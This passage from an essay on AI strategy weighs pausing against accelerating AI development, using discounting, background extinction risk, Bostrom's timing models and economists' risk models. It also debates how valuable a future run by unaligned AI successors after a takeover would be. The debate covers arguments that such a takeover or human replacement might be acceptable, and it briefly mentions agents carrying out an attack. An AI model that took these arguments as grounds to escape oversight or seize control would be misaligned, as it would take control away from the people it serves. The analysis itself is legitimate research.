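A high discount rate still isn't enough by itself to justify speed. The 9.6 percent loss assumes that nothing worthwhile happens during the pause, but people would go on living, working and inventing things. What they lose is the difference between those ten years without advanced AI and ten years with it. Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumption is that happiness has a ceiling, which people in rich economies are already near. With the same 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the planner would then accept an immediate extinction risk of only about 0.28 percent. (That is the value in their table, although their text prints it as 0.0028 percent.)

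Giving up transformative AI forever would therefore lose only 0.28 percent of the value of the best future. A ten-year delay would lose less, so a pause that lowered extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth it, even at a 3 percent discount rate. *‘The AI Dilemma’* likewise finds that allowing for economic growth without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting high risks. People who favour speed because of discounting need to show that AI would soon make life enormously better than it would otherwise be.

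### Other dangers during the pause

Researchers have also estimated the risk from extra years of exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that each year of delay might reduce AI risk by about 1 percent while adding only 0.003 percent of risk that accumulates over time. Those figures strongly favor delay. But the paper adds that inventing other new technologies could be as risky as AI. If AI would help humanity develop them safely, getting AI sooner might lower the total risk.

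An extinction risk can replace ε in the formula, because extinction during the pause would lose the whole future. In the next table, which is also illustrative, the pause still lasts ten years and lowers takeover risk from 10 to 9 percent. Only the yearly loss from waiting changes.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Pausing is better if s is below |
|---|---|
| One part in a billion (Bostrom's ceiling) | 0.999999 |
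| One part in a million (Ord's short future) | 0.999 |
| 0.003 percent (the 2022 estimate of background risk) | 0.97 |
| 0.1 percent (a higher background risk) | 0.09 |
| 1 percent (a discount rate) | −4.1 |

The near-parity threshold therefore holds only when we lose very little by waiting. With a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the ten-year pause is barely worthwhile even if successors are worthless, and if they have a tenth of our value, going ahead is better. In the bottom row, a takeover would have to be about four times as bad as a human-directed future is good for the pause to be worthwhile.

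A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no AI civilisation behind. If s is 0.5, an AI takeover would lose half of the future's value, while the pandemic would lose all of it. Accepting some extra takeover risk to reduce the risk of such a pandemic can therefore be worthwhile, unless advanced AI would itself make pandemics more likely.

### When to stop waiting

So far the choice has been between a pause of fixed length and no pause, but in practice a government or company can reconsider every year. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives an example where the risk of deploying AI falls by 10 percent of its current level each year, while people face a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Waiting another year makes sense only while the fall in deployment risk is larger than the background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily it could become rational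 to take a risk of a few percent.

When the length of the pause isn't fixed, the best length depends on s, the value given to successors. Suppose, for illustration, that deployment risk starts at 10 percent. If successors are worthless, it is worth waiting about 22 years, until the risk has fallen to about 1 percent. If s is 0.5, it is worth waiting only about 15 years, until the risk reaches 2 percent. If s is 0.9, there is almost no reason to wait. If the only loss from waiting were Bostrom's billionth a year, the corresponding waits would be about 153, 146 and 131 years. Successors of middling value can therefore shorten the best pause by years, but this matters mainly when the loss from waiting is substantial.

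Economists have built several models of how much risk to accept and when to build AI, but most have no term for s. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs economic growth against human extinction. According to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones, the acceptable risk rises with the discount rate when even infinite consumption brings only finite happiness. Growiec and Prettner set the value of a misaligned takeover at exactly zero. The zero comes from their welfare function, which counts only human consumption, not from an estimate of how AI lives would go.

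It is easy to see what a different value would do to their result. The planner's acceptable risk is divided by 1 − s, so 0.28 percent becomes 0.56 percent at s = 0.5 and 2.8 percent at s = 0.9. Above about 0.997 the planner would accept a takeover as a certainty, because even the successors' future would then be worth more than a human future without transformative AI. (This extension is an illustration.)

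*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how timing affects people who already exist. Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal question as well, but left it for later work that he says might never get done. His detailed timing model therefore doesn't update the argument of his earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*.

### Pauses that raise the risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much Δ depends on what developers do during a pause, whereas the formula treats it as a known property of the pause itself. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger model. During a pause, the second danger stops but the first continues.

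Suppose a company stops developing new models and uses all its computing power to serve customers. It learns nothing about safety, and its existing models keep running. If they have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, then by Gan's calculation the chance over a year is about 11 percent. The pause lengthens exposure to this risk without reducing it, so Δ is negative. For the same reason, a pause that begins late, when the models in use are already dangerous, can do more harm than an early one.

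Gan also describes a much better use of the time. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the computers this frees for more safety work. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work as described. These figures illustrate what is possible and are not predictions, because the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

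If Δ were as large as 67 points, most disputes about discounting would stop mattering. At a 1 percent discount rate, a one-year pause would be worth it for any s up to about 0.985. If Δ were negative, the usual sides would swap positions on the pause. Ruth, who thinks a takeover would destroy everything, would have the most reason to oppose it, while someone with an s of 1.1 would have a reason to welcome it.

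Competition can also turn Δ negative. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer with a rival six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the rival overtakes after about 12 months, and any further reduction in risk then depends on how careful the rival is. Pausing together avoids this, but it shortens the time a developer that cheats would need to catch up. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

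### Pauses that change what the future is worth

A pause could also affect V, the value of the future if humans keep control. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, longer timelines improve the future by giving society more time to deal with the other problems that rapid AI progress brings, but they also probably give authoritarian countries more control over it, which makes it worse. If the ten-year pause changed V by even 0.01%, the change would be ten thousand times the value lost to delay in the first table.

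Omar need not oppose every pause. If a pause even slightly improved how humans would govern the future, that gain would far outweigh the two billionths he loses to the delay. He would have a much stronger objection than the delay if the pause made human governance slightly worse.

A pause could also change s, the value of the successors' future as a fraction of ours. Suppose ten more years of research raised s from 0.90 to 0.91 but made takeover no less likely. With a 10 percent chance of takeover, the gain would be a thousandth of V, the value of our future. The original pause gains the same amount at s = 0.9 by reducing the risk of takeover. But developers could instead spend the extra time making systems more capable without making them kinder.

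## How valuable would a future run by AI successors be?

Raising s from 0.90 to 0.91 would add a good deal of value, but nobody knows whether s is close to 0.90. People who have thought hard about the question hold views that would put s below 0, near 0.25, or at 1 and above.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use gambles to define such numbers. They count a near-best future as more than twice as good as a mediocre one if a coin flip between the near-best future and extinction is better than the mediocre future for certain. We can define s similarly, using a choice between the successors' future for certain and a lottery that gives a human-directed future with probability q and an empty universe otherwise. If you find the two options equally good when q is 0.6, your s is 0.6.

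In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. That requires an s of at least 0.9. When he made himself guess, he said that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 percent of the value we lose by failing to align them, which makes s about 0.25. He added that more thought could change his estimate to 0 or to above 90 percent.

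### Would the successors feel anything?

The best-known case for parity is Barnett's, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). Alignment work makes AIs want what humans want. Unaligned AIs would want other things, but they would probably get them, and someone who only adds up welfare, as a total utilitarian does, has no reason to prefer one set of satisfied desires to another. Barnett concludes that alignment work is "not clearly valuable" on utilitarian grounds and plausibly about neutral. (He supports it for the sake of people alive today.)

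Barnett accepts that the argument would fail if unaligned AIs were less likely to be conscious than aligned ones, but he sees no good reason to expect this. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different brains, it may be a common result of building a sophisticated mind. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and an AI could process information in the same way. Nor does Barnett think an AI's desires matter less because they are odd. He doesn't consider a person's desire for a luxury watch worthier than an AI's desire to make a paperclip, and getting the paperclip might feel good to the AI.

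One reader thought this would not persuade many pessimists, because they see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. On that view, joy and curiosity are things humans happen to aim for, and a machine could be superb at steering without either. Octopuses may have evolved feelings for reasons unrelated to steering. The reader doubted this view of intelligence, but it shows why examples from animals can't settle the matter.

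Doubt about whether any computer could feel something matters less to s than it seems to. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that no digital mind can be conscious. If none can, the successors' future is worthless, but the human-directed future also contains only biological lives, about 10²³ at a time on Bostrom's figures. If digital minds can be conscious, humans could run 10³⁸ of them. Nearly all the expected value of both futures therefore depends on digital minds being conscious, and the doubt halves the top and the bottom of the ratio together. (This assumes that humans would build those minds.)

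We should lower s if we have reason to think that successors would lack feelings that human-made digital minds would have. Perhaps the cheapest machine for running a mine or a laboratory feels nothing, and only someone who cared about experience would pay for one that does. Barnett replies that under human rule, people would also choose designs for efficiency, since they mostly want goods and services. He also warns against treating a 70 percent chance of consciousness as a 30 percent discount, because AIs might have richer experiences than ours. If conscious successors were worth one and a half times as much as we are, a 70 percent chance of consciousness would still give an s of 1.05.

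Research on today's systems barely addresses these questions. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal activity of Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model named the inserted concept about a fifth of the time. This suggests a limited and unreliable ability to report on internal states, which a system could have without feeling anything. In January 2026 the research group Rethink Priorities published a model that weighs the evidence under many rival theories of consciousness. Its results were evidence against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisive evidence.

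Even a firm answer about those chatbots might not apply to whatever system took over, since it could have redesigned itself many times. Proving that a present chatbot was conscious would mainly show that machines can feel, which would raise the value of both the human-directed future and the successors' future. So after two years of this work, someone could still reasonably assign s any value from 0 to 1, or a value outside that range.

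### How well could their lives go?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives reasons to expect AI successors to have very good lives. Shiller assumes we will be able to build minds with whatever morally relevant traits we choose, and that leaving out human vices will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped us to survive, so we age, hold grudges and want things we can't have. Artificial people could be wise and healthy, and might need far less land and energy.

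Shiller starts from a premise most people accept, that we shouldn't take a small benefit now if future generations would lose far more as a result. He thinks it is hard to accept this and deny that we should make a comparatively small sacrifice to give future generations a large benefit. He concludes that once we can create much better lives, the "good and decent thing" is to let humanity die out and leave its resources to artificial descendants. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last, with its artificial children for company.

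Some object that struggle gives life depth. Shiller answers that designers could include struggle, and that we are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by chance. Someone who values variety could keep a few small human communities. If we tried to perfect humans instead, we would have to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and the improved humans would still need food and space. He grants that it is reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created artificial minds.

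In a 2021 chapter on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that gain much more welfare than a human from the same resources. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a brain, copy itself in minutes, or feel more intense pleasure than any human can. If the aim is to get the most welfare from a given amount of energy, such minds would be a much better use of it than biological humans.

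These arguments give a high value to artificial lives, but not necessarily to an AI takeover. Shiller's successors are good because humans chose their traits carefully, which would not be true after a takeover. Humans who kept control could also follow his advice or build super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving 99.99 percent of resources to digital minds and the rest to humans might be nearly ideal for both, since humans would still be extremely rich.

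It isn't certain that humans would do this. Defenders of human control say it keeps the option open, and Christiano gives this as his main reason for preferring aligned AI even to an unaligned AI that is probably good. Barnett replies that an option is valuable only if its holder would use it well, and that trusting humans in particular with the choice is arbitrary. He is right that humans could waste the option, but Christiano's argument depends only on people who stop to think being more likely to find a good answer than whichever AI happens to escape human control.

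Successors' lives might also go badly. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who study risks of extreme suffering, point out that pain is widespread among animals, which suggests it may be a simple way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering could build workers that feel pain if that made them work better. One of Barnett's readers raised a similar worry about fear and stress, since AIs would probably spend far more time producing things than enjoying them. For example, if each contented ruler enjoyed one unit of welfare and relied on a thousand workers who each suffered by two thousandths of a unit, the total per ruler would be minus one, so s would be negative. Humans have done something like this on factory farms, so a human-directed future carries this risk too.

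Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences instead of pleasant experiences. On their view, an AI that feels nothing could still have interests, so s could be high without consciousness. But a designer could then create trillions of programs that each want 7 to be a prime number, and all of their preferences would be satisfied forever. Anyone who thinks these programs would add no value needs a further test of which preferences matter.

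### Good lives on purpose, or as a by-product

Barnett's argument also fails if aligned AIs would create many more happy beings than unaligned ones. Some humans want to fill the universe with happy beings, and AIs that share human preferences might help them do it. Barnett thinks this is the better objection but still a weak one, because few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, humans mostly create conscious beings to use them, as they do with farm animals. Most people also want to keep wild places natural, even where a utilitarian might prefer data centres full of happy minds. AIs trained on human writing might act on utilitarian ideas more often than humans do.

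The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who warned that his job might bias him. He thinks the vast majority of value will come from agents who deliberately try to create it. A factory that employs conscious machines produces some welfare as a side effect, but someone who designs a computer to hold the best possible lives could produce vastly more with the same energy. If so, what most people want hardly matters. Suppose 10 percent of people care about using huge amounts of computation for good, while the other 90 percent compete for status by buying land on Earth or the best-looking stars. The 10 percent could then buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

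Barnett objected that a selfish AI that gives itself a wonderful experience adds as much to total happiness as an AI that gives the same experience to somebody else. Greenblatt answered that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so there would be few of them to be happy. He also suspected that present training methods produce AIs that care about achieving certain outcomes and not about their own experiences.

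To illustrate how their disagreement affects s, suppose humans spend 1 percent of their resources on creating good lives, and that this produces 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as ordinary activity does. If ordinary activity counts as 1 per unit, the human-directed future is worth 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99.

| Share successors spend on creating good lives | Value of that spending, per unit | s |
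|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 |
| 0.5 percent | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 percent | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 2 percent | 10 | 0.11 |

If deliberate spending were no better than ordinary activity, every row would give an s of 1, which is roughly Barnett's position. Greenblatt's premise is more plausible, because people who aim at something usually get more of it than people who produce it by accident. But under his premise, s depends on how generous successors are compared with humans, so it isn't necessarily low. If they were twice as generous, s would be almost 2.

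Greenblatt conceded that his points don't add up to a clear and strong case against unaligned AI. His reason for a low s is separate. He expects thoughtful humans who reflect for a long time to end up fairly close to his own values, whereas training would probably leave AIs with values that are complicated, specific and somewhat messed up. Two agents who both want to create good experiences may also disagree about which experiences are good. He guesses that the experiences one agent likes most could easily be worth 100 times less by the other's standard, and the last row of the table shows this loss.

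### Whose standard?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took up this point in the same discussion. He imagined a million possible sets of values, all using ordinary human moral ideas. Humans hold a random thousand of them, including Shah's own. An aligned AI would give his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI would draw its values at random from the full million, so it would give his an expected weight of one in a million. If only Shah's values count, s is one thousandth.

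That figure follows entirely from assuming a random draw, and Shah offered the model only to explain why anyone with values should dislike drawing them again. Barnett repeated his comparison with generational turnover and added that hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah still expects to share more with future humans than with an unaligned AI. He also thinks some humans became utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure, pain and empathy. Barnett expects AIs to feel pleasure and pain too, so the dispute returns to the question of consciousness.

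There is an older argument that small differences in values lead to very large losses. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts, and that a future could keep almost all of them and still be worthless for want of one. He used boredom as an example. A civilisation with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the stars went out. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* the value of a future is a product of many factors, so that one failure can lose most of it. If ten factors each reach 90 percent, the product is still 35 percent. If nine are perfect and the tenth is at 1 percent, the product is 1 percent. (These numbers are an illustration.)

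This is the strongest reason to expect a low s, because an AI that took power against its developers' wishes probably has at least one important thing wrong. But the argument applies equally to humans. If so few possible futures are good, most human governments would also fail to bring one about, and s would depend on which side came closer.

Christiano uses two comparisons to explain why people's intuitions differ so much. People who think of AIs as our children picture them spreading through the universe and making some strange new kind of art. He thinks it is just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange descendant of profit, because we train AIs to be useful, as we build companies to be useful. He also distinguishes between an AI that is good to have around and one that wants good things. We should avoid mistreating a conscious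 AI, but the long-run future depends much more on what it wants. Developers may also soon make AIs that are very good at seeming to deserve our sympathy.

Christiano still thinks that an AI with no special connection to human values could be a good successor. In his thought experiment, we run a simulated Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, then give that civilisation the real world. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its home and get another, which seems better for everybody than each running a 10 percent risk of extinction. We could also test whether the simulated people would make the same offer themselves, and refuse to hand over to those who wouldn't. Christiano calls this implausible as a plan, and one reader thought that predicting an alien society's behaviour might be as hard as alignment itself. But if he is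 right about the morality, a successor doesn't have to resemble humans to be good, and some unaligned AIs could have an s of 0.9 or more.

The existence of aliens can also make s negative. If living civilisations elsewhere would otherwise reach the same galaxies, an expanding AI that creates nothing of value would take those galaxies from them. An empty Earth would be better because it would leave the galaxies available to those civilisations.

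The blogger Scott Alexander offered a more practical checklist in 2024. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious, lived as separate individuals instead of one hive mind, and had something like our art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these traits might arise without anyone aiming for them, since even a paperclip maximiser has to study physics. But music seems to be an accident of how human brains work, and a process that selected AIs for a single goal would probably remove it. Even if AIs met every condition, Alexander would resist them if they took the world by force, but that objection is about our rights rather than the value of their future.

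### How good would our own future be?

These arguments are all about the successors, but s is a ratio, so a worse human-directed future also raises it. In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) asks whether altruists should work on making the future better instead of only ensuring there is one. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he argues that even if we survive, we will probably get only "a small fraction" of the value we could have had. Humanity would have to aim at a very good future to get one, and it may well not do so.

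Even if both futures are likely to be disappointing, s can be well below 1. Suppose a near-best future is worth 1 and any other future is worth 0.01. If humans have a 5 percent chance of reaching the near-best future, their future is worth about 0.06 on average. If successors have a 0.5 percent chance, theirs is worth about 0.015, so s is 0.25. If the human chance were 1 percent, s would rise to 0.75.

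The same numbers show why MacAskill cares so much about what happens after survival. If the risk of takeover is 10 percent and humans have a 5 percent chance of a near-best future, raising that chance by one percentage point is worth about 20 times as much as lowering the risk of takeover by one point. MacAskill writes of humanity losing power to "some valueless AIs", which assumes that s is about 0.

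How humans treat AIs also affects the value of a human-directed future. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AIs that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. A human-directed future might then depend on the labour of trillions of digital minds with no say in what they do. If they suffered, that future would be worth less and s would rise. If they suffered enough, it could be worse than nothing, and the ratio would stop making sense, because with a negative denominator an s of 2 means that the successors' future is twice as bad. It is then better to compare the two totals directly.

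### AI takeover or a human dictator

Human-directed futures include ones where one person or a small group uses AI to seize power. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by AI. He argues that evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AIs mainly on good behaviour and watch them more closely than any society watches its members. By his account, developers had already produced models that were kinder and more honest than people.

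But the systems that matter are the ones that take over, and a takeover is evidence that training went wrong. Because we know less about what AIs might value than about what people value, it could be evidence that the AIs' values are very bad. Davidson thinks this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects other people's authority, and training might fail to instill that respect while still giving the AI decent goals. A human takeover would also be evidence of bad values, since a person willing to seize the world is more likely than most to be callous, vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI with alien goals would have no interest in revenge.

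Davidson acknowledges that this argument could weaken if future models get most of their training from automated tasks such as writing software, with only a little aimed at kindness. That could produce AIs whose deepest drives are to make progress every minute and never fall behind schedule, and which would waste much of the universe. He still expects them to create a lot of value by human standards. His favourable account of current models also dates from January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents carried out the attack that Amodei describes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a reader recalled that people who had considered the question earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

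Even if Davidson is right, s could be well below 1, because most human-directed futures need not be dictatorships. Suppose a future under shared human government is worth 1, the successors' future 0.4 and a dictator's future 0.3. If 20 percent of human-directed futures end in dictatorship, the average human-directed future is worth 0.86 and s is about 0.47. For s to reach 1, about 86 percent of human-directed futures would have to end in dictatorship.

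## Can the case for acceleration rest on people alive today alone?

Someone with no opinion about s can still argue for speed, because people alive now will die during any delay. Bostrom makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist, and sets aside digital minds, along with aliens and theology, as "arcane" subjects. His calculations therefore don't include s, and a reader who thinks AI successors would be worthless can accept every step of the argument.

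About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. The patient still has to decide when to have it, since a better surgeon may become available later.

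### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

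*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

So x can be as high as 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The general version allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance afterwards, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better for existing people when:

*x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)*

Most of the 97 percent comes from the assumed cure for ageing. If AI only raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the highest acceptable risk would be 67 percent.

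Bostrom told one reader that he didn't intend this simple model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch.

### How long to wait

His next model adds that option and assumes that safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction each year, while existing people keep dying at 2.5 percent a year. The table, calculated from his formula, gives the delay that maximises their life expectancy.

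| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

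In the case where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by five percentage points. About 2.5 percent of people die during that year, but an immediate launch would have killed half of them anyway, so their deaths reduce the share of survivors by only about 1.25 points. After nine years the risk is down to about 19 percent. Another year of waiting would lower it by about two points, but deaths during that year would offset this by about two points, so launching then is best.

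Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. A short wait removes most of the danger if progress is fast, while slow progress means that people die waiting for little improvement in safety. The best wait is longest when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk is above 97 percent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

Bostrom then changes the assumptions about what people want. In the same 50 percent case, discounting future years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because most of the 1,400-year gain is far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years. However much better life becomes, the best wait stays above about 3.6 years, because people benefit only if the launch succeeds.

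Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this by valuing each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. With the discounting and the doubled quality still in place, the best wait rises to about 8.4 years. All of these waits are calculated from his formulas. The launch would then carry a risk of about 21 percent, which is high for a population assumed to be averse to risking its life.

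The best launch date also differs from person to person. On Bostrom's basic formula, an 80-year-old with about eight years left would want an immediate launch in this case. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting, because they are very unlikely to die in the next decade. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier date. He considers the opposing view that about 70 years is a full life and more adds little, which would favour waiting for the sake of the young. He rejects it because he thinks old age looks unappealing mainly due to the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

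### A pause at the last stage

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Researchers have to work on weaker systems until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) exists, and then they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress once AGI exists, then about a year of fast progress, then a few years at roughly the pre-AGI pace, and very slow progress after that.

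Suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives, and safety work lowers it at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months and only 10 percent a year after that. In those three months, the risk falls to about 11 percent, while about 0.6 percent of people die. Pausing for another year would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, while about 2 percent of people would die, so the best pause is three months long. In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause typically lasts months or a few years.

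If the safest progress comes at the end, hurrying there can be worthwhile. In one case where AGI would normally be five years away, Nick Bostrom's best launch date is 1.3 years away. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it widely. This argument supports both accelerating AI and pausing it.

Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and safety tests determine the length of the pause. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and to keep working after failures. As Bostrom points out, the tests are valuable only if whoever controls the launch will act on the results. A company that hurried to AGI and then ignored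 a failed test would take on the extra risk of hurrying without the protection of the pause.

He doesn't recommend a particular policy. A badly designed pause might push research into military programmes, or let computing power build up so that progress is more explosive when the pause ends. He worries less about a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. He also worries that a short pause could become permanent.

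### Lives lost and lives saved

The argument is easier to check in deaths than in years of life expectancy. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that a ten-year pause still leaves a 9 percent risk of AI takeover, that takeover kills everyone, and that successful AI ends all other deaths at once. (The calculations that follow are illustrations.)

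About 620 million people would die during the pause. Nine percent of them would have died anyway in the takeover that the pause fails to prevent, so the pause itself accounts for about 565 million deaths. Each percentage point of takeover risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. To save more lives than it loses, the pause must lower the risk by about 6.9 points, from roughly 16 percent to 9. A two-year pause needs to lower it by only about 1.4 points.

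Ruth and Omar's two-year pause, which cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, easily passes this test. It saves 820 million lives in expectation and loses about 112 million. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 9 percent clearly fails, since it saves 82 million lives and loses 565 million. But the ten-year pause is well worthwhile if the long-run future counts and AI successors have no value.

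The result depends most on how many ordinary deaths successful AI would prevent. If it prevented only half, the ten-year pause would need to lower the risk by about 3.4 points instead of 6.9. Medical progress without advanced AI would also reduce the number of lives lost to a pause. A slow rollout of cures would make less difference than one might expect, because a pause would delay the last cure as well as the first.

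Assuming a less deadly takeover, by contrast, weakens the case for a pause. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that the risk in his formulas can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If takeover killed half of all people on average, and the survivors still received the cures, the ten-year pause would have to lower the risk of takeover by about 14 percentage points.

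These figures also show a weakness in Bostrom's timing model. Sixty-two million deaths among 8.2 billion people is a yearly rate of 0.76 percent, less than a third of the 2.5 percent he assumes. Both rates are consistent with an average of about 40 remaining years of life, because most people alive today are fairly young and few will die soon. But only the deaths that happen during a short pause count against it. If the rate in his formula were 1 percent, to allow for some ageing of the population, the best wait in the 50 percent case would be about 17 years instead of 9.4.

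Barnett, who rejects the astronomical waste argument for delay, has estimated that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people. That seems too high, because only 620 million people would die from all causes in ten years at the present rate, and AI would not have saved all of them. But even a third as many deaths as he estimates would be a terrible loss if the pause achieved nothing.

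### What economists would risk

Economists have made similar calculations in which the main benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. The expected loss from one year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, while the gain is 10 percent.

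As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption. Society should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If happiness rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount, society reaches that point after 40 years. People are then 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, as in Jones's second case, the AI should run for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent. These results assume a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent. At 2 percent, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, while the AI adds only 10 percent, so society should not turn it on.

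Even unlimited wealth wouldn't justify much more risk in the cautious cases. According to the summary post *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a year of life worth six units today could never be worth more than seven in the 4 percent case, however rich people became. Someone offered infinite consumption should then refuse any gamble with more than about a one-in-seven chance of extinction. (The one-in-seven figure is an illustration.)

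The result changes if AI lengthens lives. A second smartphone is worth less than the first, but avoiding death from cancer and avoiding death from AI are the same kind of benefit, "in the same units", as Jones puts it. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he explains that if AI cut mortality in half, the acceptable risk would rise from 4 percent to 25 percent or more. Bostrom's simple formula would allow a 50 percent risk for a doubling of life expectancy. The economists' models therefore support taking large risks mainly when AI is expected to save lives, and the medical forecast matters much more than the growth forecast.

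Jones models a population that stays constant forever, not only the people alive today. The population's size cancels out because it multiplies both the gain and the loss. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a person-affecting view. It also doesn't depend on AI successors being valuable, since he counts only human welfare and sets the value of death at zero.

He has since examined how much society should spend on making AI safer, using the Covid pandemic as a benchmark. He estimates that society gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Someone who accepts his case for taking risks with AI could still want to spend far more on reducing those risks.

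*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. An ageing head of an AI company who decides when to launch would have this motive. Better safety techniques might then bring the launch forward by lowering the risk to a level that such a person would accept but that was still too high for everyone else.

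### Do existing people care only about themselves?

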